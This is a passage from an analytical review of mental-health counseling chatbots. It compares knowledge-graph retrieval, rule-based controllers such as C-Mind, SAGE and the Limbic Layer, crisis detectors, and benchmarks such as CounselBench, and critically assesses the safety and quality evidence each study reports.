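The factor $p(K \mid q)$ is the chance that the search returns $K$, and $p(r \mid q, K)$ is the chance that the model writes $r$ given $q$ and $K$. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *BiGraph-Diffuse* to describe their counseling chatbot. Like KEMI, their chatbot keeps only the best match, $K^*$, so the search always returns the same result for the same message and the sum reduces to a single term, $p(r \mid q, K^*)$.

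Keeping only the best match avoids adding a new source of variation, but it doesn't remove an existing one, because a closed-book chatbot doesn't search. The replies become less varied than a closed-book chatbot's only if having $K^*$ in its input makes the model likely to produce fewer different replies.

Suppose it does. Here are invented probabilities for replies to the user who lost a job, using cases A and B from above:

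| Reply | Closed-book | After case A | After case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 30% | 85% | 4% |
| Gives harmless advice about sleep | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| Suggests a drink before bed | 5% | 1% | 1% |

Case B had the higher score, so the chatbot retrieves it. The replies become much more predictable, but they concentrate around the wrong one. Their entropy, a standard measure of spread, falls from 1.14 bits to 0.32. Although the dangerous suggestion becomes rarer, the chatbot now asks about suicide 4% of the time instead of 30%, and that is the most important question for this user.

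The consistency also applies only to identical messages. People describe the same trouble in different words, and small differences can change which case KEMI retrieves. If 70% of people in this situation wrote messages that led to case A and 30% wrote messages that led to case B, about 61% would get the question about suicide, and whether a person got it would depend heavily on their phrasing.

Filtering the graph is a separate safeguard. If reviewers remove every harmful case, $p(K \mid q)$ becomes zero for those cases, and the chance of a harmful reply is

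$$p(\text{harm} \mid q) = \sum_{K\ \text{safe}} p(\text{harm} \mid q, K)\, p(K \mid q)$$

This is a weighted average of how often the model writes something harmful after reading harmless material, and filtering the graph does nothing to bring those rates to zero. In the invented example, both cases are harmless, yet the chatbot still suggests a drink 1% of the time because it learned that suggestion in training, and filtering the graph doesn't change the model. Nor does it filter COMET's guesses, which go into the same prompt and are new for each message.

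A filter would not catch case B either. A fixed bedtime is good advice for a student before exams, and a reviewer who saw it in the graph would be right to approve it. The advice becomes harmful only when the search retrieves it in place of a question about suicide.

Experiments on larger models support distinguishing the safety of the graph from the safety of the model. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time when given safe documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) found that some models, but not all, became less safe when given documents that were on the same topic as a harmful request but didn't contain the answer. Both studies used requests for harmful information, so their rates may not apply to emotional support.

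A filter is still worth having. KEMI can follow a retrieved response quite closely, as it did with the friends, so deleting a bad response from the graph should prevent most replies that would have copied it, without retraining the model. But the filter only stops the chatbot from copying harmful responses from the graph, so "fail-safe" greatly overstates the protection it gives.

The proposed alarm addresses a different danger and is also untested. It relies on a program trained on 2,450 messages to rate the intensity of negative emotion. That intensity isn't the same as risk, because a person who has decided to die may write calmly.

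### When no expert-built graph exists

Deng and colleagues, who used a mined graph, concede that a suitable graph is probably hard to obtain in some applications. Later teams have mostly used other kinds of knowledge that are easier to get.

Cheng and colleagues started with 500 passages from psychology texts. Software picked out important terms and linked each one to the sentences and passages that contain it. The links have no labels such as "causes" or "treats", because the team considers extracting such relations automatically to be expensive and inaccurate for clinical text. A search starts from the terms in the conversation, spreads to related terms through shared sentences and returns five passages. A diffusion language model then writes the reply, starting with a blank text and filling in words over many passes instead of writing from left to right.

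The experiment includes a comparison that KEMI's lacked, between a graph and ordinary search with the same model. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the replies from 0 to 1 for empathy, support, authenticity and safety combined:

| How the chatbot found passages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.785 | 0.834 |
| Similarity of whole passages | 0.798 | 0.851 |
| LinearRAG, an earlier graph method | 0.806 | 0.859 |
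| BiGraph-RAG, the new graph method | 0.824 | 0.883 |

In English, ordinary retrieval added 0.013 and the new graph added a further 0.026. This is some evidence that the graph format helps, at least for finding the right passages. The model is given only the text, not the graph.

The gains are small, and the judge may exaggerate differences. The judge scored the full system about 0.28 higher than GPT-4o, while three licensed psychologists who scored 100 conversations rated it only 0.09 higher. The psychologists did not score a version without retrieval, so no human ratings show whether the passages helped.

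The effect on safety is unclear. Cheng and colleagues write that retrieval changed safety scores by at most 0.002, but in their main results their own model's score rose from 0.890 to 0.932 in English and from 0.911 to 0.956 in Chinese. PsyLLM, a competing model without retrieval, scored 0.944 in English. The psychologists rated the full system and GPT-4o almost equally safe, at 0.928 and 0.924.

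Xu and colleagues used no source texts. Their chatbot practices on simulated users, and when a reply reveals something about what the user needs, it stores a short note on what to do in that situation. It later retrieves the notes that fit. No mental-health professional wrote the notes, and when another language model sorted them by type, only 1.6% concerned safety or boundaries. The team says clinical use would require filtering the notes and having humans validate their safety.

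That check might be quick. The average score rose from 70.5 with no notes to 80.1 with 100 notes, but only to 82.9 with the full memory. A psychologist could probably review 100 short notes in a day or two, whereas HEAL has 13,416 responses. If most of the benefit comes from a small store of general strategies, experts could write one themselves. But replies scored higher when they improved the simulated users' mood, and a store that small would leave out most rare and dangerous situations.

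By 2026 the field had largely moved from small models with added knowledge to general language models. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift through 146 studies. Retrieval has also become more selective. Luo and colleagues keep KEMI's small model but discard COMET's irrelevant inferences and retrieve five example exchanges that match the user's problem and personality. Their chatbot scores higher than KEMI on word overlap, but it still picks each word by random sampling.

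## C-Mind, SAGE and the Limbic Layer: choosing the next step before the model writes

KEMI gives its language model a retrieved case and lets the model decide how to use it. In a stricter design, a separate program chooses the next counseling step, such as asking about suicidal thoughts or suggesting a way to sleep better, and the language model only puts that step into words. The designers can also forbid some steps, such as offering a diagnosis, and can stop the model from writing anything in a crisis.

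If fixed rules choose the step, the same message at the same point in a conversation always leads to the same step. The wording still varies, which is mostly harmless as long as the model follows the step. The program never chooses a forbidden step, but the model can still take one, for example by naming a disorder when it was told only to ask a question. A halt replaces the model's reply with prewritten text, so it is the only part of the design that removes the randomness completely.

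KEMI's language model also names a strategy before it replies, but no rule can overrule its choice.

### One turn under a governing graph

Tao, Fenn, Parent and colleagues describe C-Mind, a chatbot of the stricter kind, in a 2026 medRxiv preprint. C-Mind uses a graph of 354 nodes to control a language model across eight types of psychotherapy, according to *Clinical knowledge graphs tame rogue therapy chatbots* (2026), a summary of the preprint on the health-technology site Yesil Science.

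The following example shows how such a system might handle one turn with the user who lost a job in March, lies awake until four and asks what the point is. The rules and numbers are illustrative and don't come from C-Mind.

A crisis detector reads the message first. Suppose it scores the risk at 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. "What's the point" is worrying but ambiguous, and the halt rule applies only at 0.80 or above, so the conversation continues.

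The program then looks in the graph for the permitted next steps. One link from the user's situation leads to advice about getting up at the same time every day, and another leads to a question about suicidal thoughts. If the program has also matched the message to hopelessness, a rule blocks the sleep advice until the user has answered the question. The rule applies however well the sleep advice matches, whereas KEMI could miss the question if a case about sleep had a higher similarity score.

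The program now gives the language model a narrow instruction: acknowledge the layoff, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and offer no advice yet. Another program can compare the draft with the instruction before the user sees it. Finally, the system saves a record of the turn, which might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Crisis detector | 0.46, below the halt threshold of 0.80 |
| Matched nodes | job loss, poor sleep, hopelessness |
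| Rule applied | ask about suicidal thoughts before giving advice |
| Provenance of the rule | guideline, name of the approving psychologist, date |
| Step blocked | fixed rising time |
| Instruction and reply | full text of both |

All of this depends on the program reading the message correctly. If it had matched only job loss and poor sleep, the same rules would have allowed the advice about when to get up, and nothing in the record would have looked wrong.

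### What C-Mind's tests found

Yesil Science gives these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 117 vignettes: does C-Mind choose the care that guidelines recommend? | 99.1% |
| 18 high-risk cases | all 18 detected, 16 hard halts |
| 277 adversarial probes of the crisis detector | 96.7% sensitivity, 95.4% specificity |
| 600 dialogues with suicidal thoughts: does C-Mind flag the crisis by the critical turn? | 98.5% |
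| Do repeated runs follow the same decision path? | 99.1% |
| Turns with unrequested clinical monologues | 9%, compared with 100% without the graph |

The first result means C-Mind chose correctly in 116 of 117 cases. Choosing care for a clear written case is easier than interpreting a person who hints and changes the subject. A high score also isn't surprising if the same team wrote both the cases and the graph.

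Detecting all 18 high-risk cases is encouraging, but the sample is small. A detector that misses one crisis in ten would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time. The two cases without a hard halt are not necessarily failures, since someone who describes a suicide attempt from ten years ago may need a follow-up question more than an interruption.

The 600 dialogues provide a much larger test, but it favors early alarms, since a detector that flagged every user's opening message would score 100%. The score therefore needs to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, and the available rate comes from the adversarial probes instead of the dialogues. On those probes, the detector wrongly flagged 4.6% of harmless messages, which corresponds to a specificity (the share of harmless messages it correctly leaves alone) of 95.4%.

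The last row is about overstepping, a harm that a store of true facts does little to prevent. Without its graph, the model lectured the user on every turn and also gave diagnoses and medication advice. C-Mind never gave either, but it still lectured on 9% of turns, so the model doesn't always follow its instructions. This is the best reported evidence that prescribing the next step improves a chatbot's conduct. But a model that lectures on every turn is a weak baseline, and a few lines in its prompt asking for short replies without diagnoses might have closed much of the gap. Yesil Science dismisses prompting as "a fool's errand" without reporting a test of it.

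Yesil Science does not report a version of C-Mind without the graph, or one without the crisis detector. The detection figures therefore describe a detector that could probably be used with any chatbot.

Karmiris (2026), in *Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling*, separated the effects of two parts similar to C-Mind's in a system without a graph. One part retrieves passages from clinical guidelines, and the other catches crises before the model writes. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 5. Removing retrieval lowered the score for following established clinical practice from 4.14 to 3.40, while the safety score depended mainly on the crisis rules. The evidence is weak because Karmiris built and tested the system alone, but the pattern is plausible and suggests that C-Mind would keep much of its performance in crises without the graph.

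Yesil Science also doesn't name the people who wrote C-Mind's nodes. It reports that all 354 have auditable provenance, but a traceable source doesn't mean that a mental-health professional chose or approved the node, so it's unclear whether experts built the graph. C-Mind is small enough for one professional to review, while HEAL has about 62 times as many nodes. At ten minutes per node, checking C-Mind's nodes would take about 59 hours, plus time for the links.

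Simulated patients and prepared cases supplied nearly all of this evidence. C-Mind still needs a trial with real users.

### When should the model stop?

A rule that stops the model from replying doesn't need a knowledge graph. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists developed its conversational content, and the research team checks its replies every week. When a user writes an expression such as "suicidal", "death" or "giving up", the system suspends the model and shows a fixed screen with 24-hour crisis lines.

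Keywords are easy to check but crude. Someone giving up smoking or mourning a parent could trigger the screen, while the message about the layoff contains none of these expressions. Karmiris's system also compares messages with example crisis messages, which should catch more paraphrases. When it flags a message, it skips the language model and sends a prepared reply with local emergency contacts.

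*MindGuard*, Sword Health's announcement of its own crisis classifiers, argues that general safety filters treat a past suicide attempt like a current intention, so they either interrupt conversations needlessly or miss real crises. Sword Health has a product to promote, but simple arithmetic supports the concern about interruptions.

If C-Mind's detector did as well in everyday use as on the adversarial probes, and one message in 100 signaled a crisis, then among 10,000 messages it would catch about 97 of the 100 crises and raise about 455 false alarms. If every alarm caused a halt, more than four in five halts would interrupt someone who was not in crisis. Ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than probes meant to fool the detector, so there should be fewer false alarms in practice. But crises may also be rarer than one message in 100, which would make a larger share of the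 alarms false.

Even a correct halt has a drawback, because the chatbot stops talking and shows a phone number just after a person has admitted to wanting to die. Crisis-line volunteers instead ask whether the person has a plan and how soon they intend to act on it. A chatbot could do some of this with prepared questions instead of generated ones, but someone would then have to be ready to take over. A product website for a chatbot also named C-Mind, which may or may not be the same system, lists crisis care as something the chatbot does not handle and advertises escalation to human care "when needed".

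### What an audit trail can do

Yesil Science reports that reviewers can reconstruct every C-Mind decision, turn by turn. A record of nodes and rules lets the team find and correct the rule behind a bad reply, then search for every other conversation in which the system applied it. That search matters most once a chatbot has many users, because the team can follow up with people who received the same bad advice.

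A graph can make an error traceable without preventing it. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested this with a rare-disease graph by planting 15 errors in the knowledge given to a language model. The model avoided repeating 12 of them by relying on what it had learned in training, but it repeated two. All 15 could still be traced to the source that the graph cited for them. That may be good enough for a drug reference that specialists check, but finding a faulty rule a week after a conversation about suicide may be too late.

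The trail also contains only what the system detected. If the system misses a hint of hopelessness, the trail will still list the nodes it matched and the rule it applied, and both may look fine. To find such mistakes, a clinician has to read what the user wrote, which is slow and requires access to highly private messages.

Audit trails don't require a graph either. Karmiris's system saves the passages it retrieved, the risk category it assigned and the reply. It also computes a hash for each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Each hash depends on the previous one, so a company could not rewrite an old entry after a complaint without detection. The hashes don't affect the quality of the advice.

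### SAGE: learning the next step from hotline chats

*SAGE* (Aharon, Ben Dayan and colleagues, 2026) learns how to choose the next step from real crisis chats instead of following written rules. It suggests replies to volunteers at an Israeli crisis service, who decide what to send, whereas C-Mind has no human between the model and the person in distress.

The team used 150 Hebrew chats that volunteers had marked as involving suicidal thoughts. A licensed clinical psychologist sorted the volunteers' messages into three kinds of step: reflection, which echoes the person's thoughts and feelings; exploration, which asks the person to say more, including about plans for suicide; and suggestion, which offers a new outlook or a way to cope. At 2,258 points in the chats, SAGE had to predict which kind or kinds of step the volunteer took next.

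SAGE's graph mostly records conversations rather than facts about mental health. It has 5,325 nodes for messages, with links that show their order. The professional knowledge is in 20 nodes for suicide-risk categories, such as hopelessness. These categories come from a lexicon of more than 4,000 phrases, which psychologists and computer scientists based on established theories and questionnaires. Other nodes represent the chats and 29 kinds of problem. The graph contains no coping steps or safety rules.

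SAGE links a message to a risk category only if the message contains one of the lexicon's phrases exactly. The graph has 846 such links, so at least 84% of its messages have none. Some of these are the volunteers' own messages, which SAGE doesn't search for phrases. Exact matching avoids false matches but misses any phrase that isn't in the lexicon.

A neural network then passes information along the links, with separate settings for each type of link. This updates each message's vector with information from the messages around it and from any risk categories. The network uses the vector of the person's latest message to compute a probability for each of the three steps.

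The team measured the predictions using F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. With $TP$ and $TN$ for the correct yes and no predictions, and $FP$ and $FN$ for the wrong ones,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Version | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no graph | 0.60 | 0.12 |
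| Graph of the messages | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Full graph, with risk categories and details of the session | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The text-only version had learned very little, with an MCC of 0.12. Its F1 of 0.60 is less informative, because a program that predicted all three steps every time would score about the same on these data.

The jump to 0.57 shows that the course of the conversation matters, but not that the conversation has to be in a graph. The text-only version was a fairly small Hebrew language model, and if it received only the latest message, the graph versions had history that it didn't. A fairer comparison would be with a modern language model that reads the whole chat as plain text. The graph versions also received each message's position as a fraction of the session's total length. This helps with old transcripts if volunteers tend to make suggestions late in a chat, but nobody knows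 the total length during a live chat.

The expert lexicon contributed very little. Together with the session details, it raised the MCC from 0.57 to 0.59. With roughly 280 test points from about 19 chats, the 0.02 gain could easily be due to chance. Aharon and colleagues overstate the result when they call these additions "essential for best performance".

More fundamentally, SAGE, like KEMI, only learns to imitate human supporters. The psychologist labeled the kind of step each volunteer took but did not judge whether it was a good idea. SAGE was also weakest on suggestions, missing 42% of those the volunteers made.

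The team used Gemma 3 12B to write the reply. The chats are so sensitive that they needed a model small enough to run on their own computers. Gemma receives the chosen step with a definition, the last five messages, and eight vectors that a program computes from the graph and places in front of the text as if they were words. A reviewer can read the chosen step but not the vectors, so SAGE's use of the graph is much harder to audit than a rule with a name and a source.

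The team scored the replies on how closely their meaning resembled the volunteers' messages. Gemma scored 0.617 before training on the chats and 0.690 after. Adding the graph raised the score to 0.698, and adding the chosen step raised it to 0.701, but this last increase was not statistically significant. So most of the gain came from ordinary training on the chats. Telling the model which step to take, the central idea of this design, hardly changed how closely its replies matched the volunteers' messages.

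### What one psychologist's preference can show

A psychologist who specializes in suicide prevention then compared SAGE with the trained model that had neither the graph nor the chosen step. Without knowing which was which, the psychologist preferred SAGE in 50.2% of 307 comparisons and the other model in 34.5%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the psychologist preferred SAGE 59% of the time.

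The psychologist's preference for SAGE is real but modest. The psychologist judged some comparisons twice and nearly always gave the same answer, with an agreement score of 0.91 out of 1. This shows that the judgments were stable, but not that another clinician would share them. The two clinicians in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues often disagreed. The statistical test for SAGE's advantage also treats the 307 comparisons as independent, although many come from the same chats.

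The psychologist cited empathy more often than safety as a reason for preferring SAGE. Empathy was cited in 97% of SAGE's wins and safety in 37%, or about 57 of the 307 comparisons. The losing model lacked both the graph and the chosen step, so the result can't separate their effects.

Two of the paper's strongest examples show the difference. In one, a man says that he sometimes wants to end it. Both models' replies express worry, and SAGE's adds a question about whether he intends to die that night. In the other, a woman who was recently manic is home alone with suicidal thoughts and asks how to avoid doing something she'll regret. The simpler model's reply suggests going to sleep, while SAGE's proposes to "think together about what can be done to ease this pain".

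Aharon and colleagues count both replies as successes. The first clearly is, but SAGE's reply to the woman leaves out questions about her intentions and whether someone could come over. A written rule could have required both questions, but a program that predicts what volunteers usually do doesn't guarantee them, so the volunteer has to make sure they are asked.

### The Limbic Layer: a controller without a graph

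Limbic, a mental-health software company, puts a layer of clinical reasoning between the user and a general language model. Limbic's *Our Science* describes this Limbic Layer as proprietary AI built by ten people with doctorates in fields including machine learning, psychology and medicine. The company presents the layer as a way of reasoning about a therapy session and doesn't mention a knowledge graph.

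*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested the Limbic Layer with 227 participants. The figures here come from the company's own account. The participants were adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, according to *AI Outperformed Therapists*, an article on the trial by the care provider Emora Health. Each had one typed session of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The team randomly assigned them to a language model alone, the same model with the Limbic Layer, or one of six licensed therapists.

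Twenty-two clinicians then rated the anonymized transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of skill in CBT, without knowing who or what had led each session. Models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than the same models alone, and clinicians preferred them 83% of the time on criteria that included avoiding harm. The gain was similar for GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. This is a much better comparison than C-Mind's or SAGE's because it uses live conversations, many blinded raters and several models with the same layer.

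The layer also outscored the therapists, but this is less impressive than it sounds because there were only six of them and they had to type, without hearing or seeing the person. The scale also gives higher scores for features of a well-run CBT session, such as a clear structure, that a program built for CBT can produce every time. The participants rated the layer and the therapists about equally.

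Limbic has a strong interest in these results, and Therapist Brief, a newsletter for therapists, points out that the study's lead authors are affiliated with the company. Random assignment, blinded raters and a plan registered in advance make it harder for that interest to affect the scores, but they don't prevent a company from choosing a scale that suits its product or giving the rival models a minimal prompt. The newsletter adds that the study does not establish how the system compares with standard therapy on patients' recovery, how many people drop out, or what harm occurs.

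Limbic does report recovery rates, but from an observational study of 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users of its app. Among those with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Nobody assigned people to these groups, so the difference of 19 percentage points doesn't measure how much the layer helped. The layer does more during structured sessions than in open conversation, so the people with the most exposure probably did more of those sessions, and they may have been more motivated or less ill from the start. Some were also seeing a human therapist through England's public health service.

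### Is it the graph or the rules?

The Limbic trial shows that a controlling layer can improve clinicians' ratings of a chatbot, apparently without a graph. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes an even simpler controller, a second language model that tracks the time and the conversation. It signals when the chatbot should move from building a connection to understanding the problem, then to a therapeutic exercise and a polite ending. The researchers found that such a chatbot could get through a basic session but had trouble adapting to the individual.

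C-Mind's graph could in principle be rewritten as a long list of if-then rules, and a program that followed the list would make the same choices. The graph format by itself therefore can't improve the replies, but it can make the rules easier to check. A program can search the graph for every route from hopelessness to advice about sleep and confirm that each one first passes through the question about suicide. Checking a long written protocol by hand is slow, and a language model given the protocol as a prompt may not follow it anyway.

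*CareGraph* (2026), which covers a general health system, is similarly modest about its graph. In an audit of 400 patients' data, the team could trace every entry to its source row. But the paper describes the graph's contribution so far as a record of relationships and provenance "rather than a demonstrated graph-reasoning advantage", and leaves a comparison of the system with and without the graph for later. A graph may well be worth building to help reviewers, even if users never notice a difference.

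The case for expert rules is stronger in theory than in these experiments. A clinician is better placed than a programmer to decide that a question about suicide should come before advice about sleep, but none of the reported comparisons tests professionals' rules against a layperson's. In SAGE, the part with the clearest clinical origin added 0.02 to the MCC. In the Limbic trial, the layer's gain could come from clinical knowledge, the extra processing before each reply, or more detailed instructions, and outsiders can't inspect the layer to find out which.

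A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give one language model the same rules, written by professionals, in two forms: as a graph that controls each step and as plain text in the prompt. A third version would also use a graph to control each step, but a language model would write the rules. All three would have the same crisis detector. If the first two did equally well, the graph format would not be improving the replies. If the third did as well as the first, at least on ordinary conversations, professionals could reserve their time for writing the crisis rules.

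## Three tests of whether retrieved knowledge helps

Most chatbots with a store of knowledge work more like KEMI than C-Mind because they give the model relevant material without prescribing the next step. Three studies published between 2024 and 2026 tested whether such material improves a model's answers. Retrieval reduced false statements in one study, increased failures in another and had mixed effects in the third. None of the studies used an expert-built graph or a live conversation with a person in distress.

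### A graph and a vector store

In *Mitigating Hallucinations Using Ensemble of Knowledge Graph and Vector Store*, Muqtadir, Yousaf and colleagues (2024) let language models look things up in a vector store, a database that returns the documents closest in meaning to a question, and in GENA, a mined graph about nutrition and mental health. GENA's makers searched for research abstracts using almost three million pairs of terms, each combining one of 676 mental-health terms with a term from another area of health.

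A program translates each question into a formal search of the graph. For "What genetic factors are linked to bipolar disorder?", it looks for genetic markers linked to the bipolar disorder node. Another program merges the results from the two stores, drops the weak ones and ranks the rest by a weighted sum of their scores for similarity to the question, factual accuracy and relevance to the context. This program can also check a treatment mentioned in a document against the graph. The language model then writes an answer from the top results.

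The reported gains are large. Hallucinations fell from 22% to 5%, and accuracy rose from 78% to 92%. Medical experts' ratings of relevance rose from 70% to 88%, and satisfaction among patients and health professionals rose from 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

But none of the paper's three test questions is about mental health. They cover the symptoms and treatment of high blood pressure, how metformin interacts with insulin, and what problems the cholesterol drug atorvastatin can cause. A graph about nutrition and mental health is an odd source for atorvastatin's side effects. Muqtadir and colleagues also don't report how many answers they checked or what they counted as a hallucination, so the drop from 22% to 5% is hard to interpret.

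They also measured how many words the answers shared with reference answers, using the average of five overlap scores:

| Model | Without the combined search | Both stores | More weight on the vector store | More weight on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, with extra training on mental health | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Mistral | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Zephyr | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

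All three models did better with more weight on the graph than with more weight on the vector store. This could mean that the graph format helps, or just that GENA contained more of what the reference answers mentioned. The choice of model mattered far more than the weighting. Zephyr without the combined search scored more than three times as high as Gemma with its best setting.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early attempt to use a knowledge graph to fact-check mental-health chatbots. It covers only factual errors and doesn't test how a chatbot should answer someone who is upset.

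### A gate that decides when to search

*When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a chatbot should search at all in response to a given message, because a person who writes that their father died last week may not need a passage from a leaflet.

Their store is a set of 40 public documents, not a graph. Some describe ways to cope with problems such as anxiety, grief and poor sleep. Others explain conditions such as depression and panic, and the rest cover safety, including crisis response and caution with medication. The researchers assembled the set themselves and don't mention a clinician checking it passage by passage. A program cuts the documents into overlapping pieces of 220 words and finds the three that best match a message. It uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks pieces higher when they share words with the message, especially rare ones.

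The team fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, on MentalChat16K, a collection of counseling questions and answers, partly synthetic and partly from anonymized transcripts. They then ran the tuned model without retrieval (closed-book), with retrieval for every message, and with retrieval only when a gate allowed it. Because the model stayed the same, any difference between the three runs should come from the retrieval policy.

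The gate works as follows. A safety rule first looks for fixed patterns that indicate suicide, self-harm, abuse, an immediate crisis or an unsafe request about medication. If it finds one, the program searches the safety documents. Otherwise the model writes a closed-book draft and rates it from 1 to 5 on three points: how much the user needs an explanation ($u_{\text{info}}$), how much they need coping advice ($u_{\text{cope}}$), and how vague the draft is ($u_{\text{spec}}$). The program then retrieves if

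$$\max(u_{\text{info}}, u_{\text{cope}}) \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{u_{\text{info}} + u_{\text{cope}} + u_{\text{spec}}}{3} \ge 3.25$$

If neither condition holds, the user gets the draft. The second condition rarely matters. The ratings are whole numbers, so when neither need reaches 4, the average can reach 3.25 only if the model rates its draft as very vague and both needs as moderate.

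The earlier message about the layoff and the sleepless nights doesn't mention suicide, so the fixed patterns would probably miss it. If the model rates the need for explanation at 2, the need for coping advice at 4 and vagueness at 3, the program searches only the coping documents, which include advice on sleep. It searches the safety documents only when the safety rule applies. None of the three ratings measures danger, so the program has no other way to catch a hint that the patterns miss.

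### CounselBench, a test written by clinicians

Oh and colleagues used *CounselBench*, a benchmark that Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) developed with 100 American mental-health professionals. The first of its two parts uses 100 real questions from CounselChat, a website where counselors answer the public. The professionals rated answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the site's own therapists without knowing who had written them. Five professionals rated each answer, which produced 2,000 evaluations.

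Llama 3.3 scored 4.29 out of 5 overall, and the therapists scored 2.60. The therapists had written informal posts for a website, so their score doesn't measure their work with clients. The raters flagged 14% of Llama's answers and 17% of the therapists' for medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

For the second part, Li and colleagues identified six failures in the models' answers: naming a medication, suggesting a particular therapy technique, speculating about symptoms, judging the person, sounding apathetic and making unsupported assumptions. Ten clinicians each wrote two realistic questions designed to provoke each failure, for a total of 120. Five other practitioners then judged the answers of nine models. On the questions designed to provoke a therapy suggestion, the models suggested a technique in between 20% and 85% of their answers, and GPT-5 did so most often.

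### More retrieval, more failures

On the 100 real questions, retrieval made almost no difference. Searching for every message raised the tuned model's specificity score from 3.92 to 3.97 out of 5 and lowered its overall score from 4.15 to 4.12. With the gate, the overall score was 4.17.

The 120 adversarial questions showed a clearer difference. Oh and colleagues report rates, which convert to these numbers of failures:

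| Failure (20 questions each) | Untuned model, no retrieval | Tuned, closed-book | Tuned, constant retrieval | Tuned, selective retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a therapy technique | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Speculates about symptoms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes unsupported assumptions | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The other three failures combined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average failure rate | 0 | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.025 |

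Constant retrieval raised the average failure rate from 0.025 to 0.092, mostly because the number of answers suggesting therapy rose from 2 to 8 out of 20. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap that large in therapy suggestions about 6% of the time. A looser gate, which searched for 43% of the questions, gave five failures in total, compared with three for the strict gate and 11 for constant retrieval.

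Selective retrieval added no failures, but the gate opened for only nine of the 120 questions. The other 111 got the closed-book draft. Any policy that rarely searches will score about the same as never searching. The experiment is decent evidence that this chatbot shouldn't search every time, but weak evidence that the gate opens for the right questions, because the researchers didn't compare it with opening the gate for nine random questions.

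The untuned model's results are a problem for the whole approach. Gemma had no failures on the adversarial questions before the team trained it on counseling data, so a developer choosing among the four versions for those questions would pick the one with neither tuning nor documents. The untuned model also had the highest overall score on the real questions, at 4.39. Its one disadvantage was that 4% of its answers to those questions contained medical advice, compared with none of the tuned model's. The team didn't test the untuned model with retrieval, so we don't know whether the documents would have harmed a model that started with no failures.

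### Can we trust the zero?

A language model judged all of these answers, but Li and colleagues found that such judges miss many problems. On the adversarial questions, the best of eight AI judges had an F1 score of only 0.50 against human experts. On the real questions, most AI judges caught none of the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged as toxic or incorrect.

When human practitioners judged the nine models in CounselBench, the average failure rates ranged from 21% to 38%. The highest rate in the study by Oh and colleagues is 9.2%. Gemma 4 is newer than those models and may be more careful, but it would be surprising if such a small model never failed on 120 questions that clinicians wrote to provoke failures. The judge probably missed many failures. If it missed them equally often in all four versions, constant retrieval would still be the worst, but it may have spotted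 named techniques more easily than an apathetic tone.

Oh and colleagues knew of this problem and asked experts to review a small set of the riskier examples:

| Experts' judgment | Closed-book | Constant retrieval | Selective retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Too vague or unhelpful | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Safety or boundary concern | 9 | 12 | 10 |

The "best reply" counts add up to 16, which is probably the number of questions. If so, the experts had concerns about more than half of the replies even without retrieval. These questions were riskier than average, but the result still suggests that the AI judge was lenient. The experts agreed with the AI judge that constant retrieval was the least safe. They raised 12 concerns about its replies, compared with 10 for selective retrieval and 9 for no retrieval. With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable by itself.

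The tests also differ in what they count as a failure. CounselBench penalizes a reply that suggests a specific therapy technique, because the professionals thought such techniques need tailoring and supervision. The clinicians in the Limbic trial scored chatbots on skill in cognitive behavioral therapy, so a reply that used its techniques well would have gained points. Coping documents consist largely of techniques, such as grounding exercises for panic, and the model probably just repeated them when it was given such a document.

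The same would likely happen with an expert-built graph. If psychologists approve the triple "panic, responds to, grounding exercise" and the chatbot retrieves it, the reply may well suggest the exercise and fail this test, even though the triple is correct.

### PrimeKG and a quiz about psychiatric drugs

The most recent test of graph material uses PrimeKG, a medical graph. In *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) built PrimeKG by merging 20 existing resources, including databases of drugs, genes and side effects. It covers 17,080 diseases and has about four million links. It has 129,375 nodes, according to *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, which used PrimeKG to look for Alzheimer's drugs. PrimeKG's curation is therefore mostly the work that went into the source databases, plus the merging of duplicate names.

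PrimeKG has three kinds of links between drugs and diseases. An indication means the drug is an approved treatment for the disease. A contraindication means people with the disease should generally not take the drug. Off-label use means doctors prescribe the drug for the disease without formal approval for that purpose.

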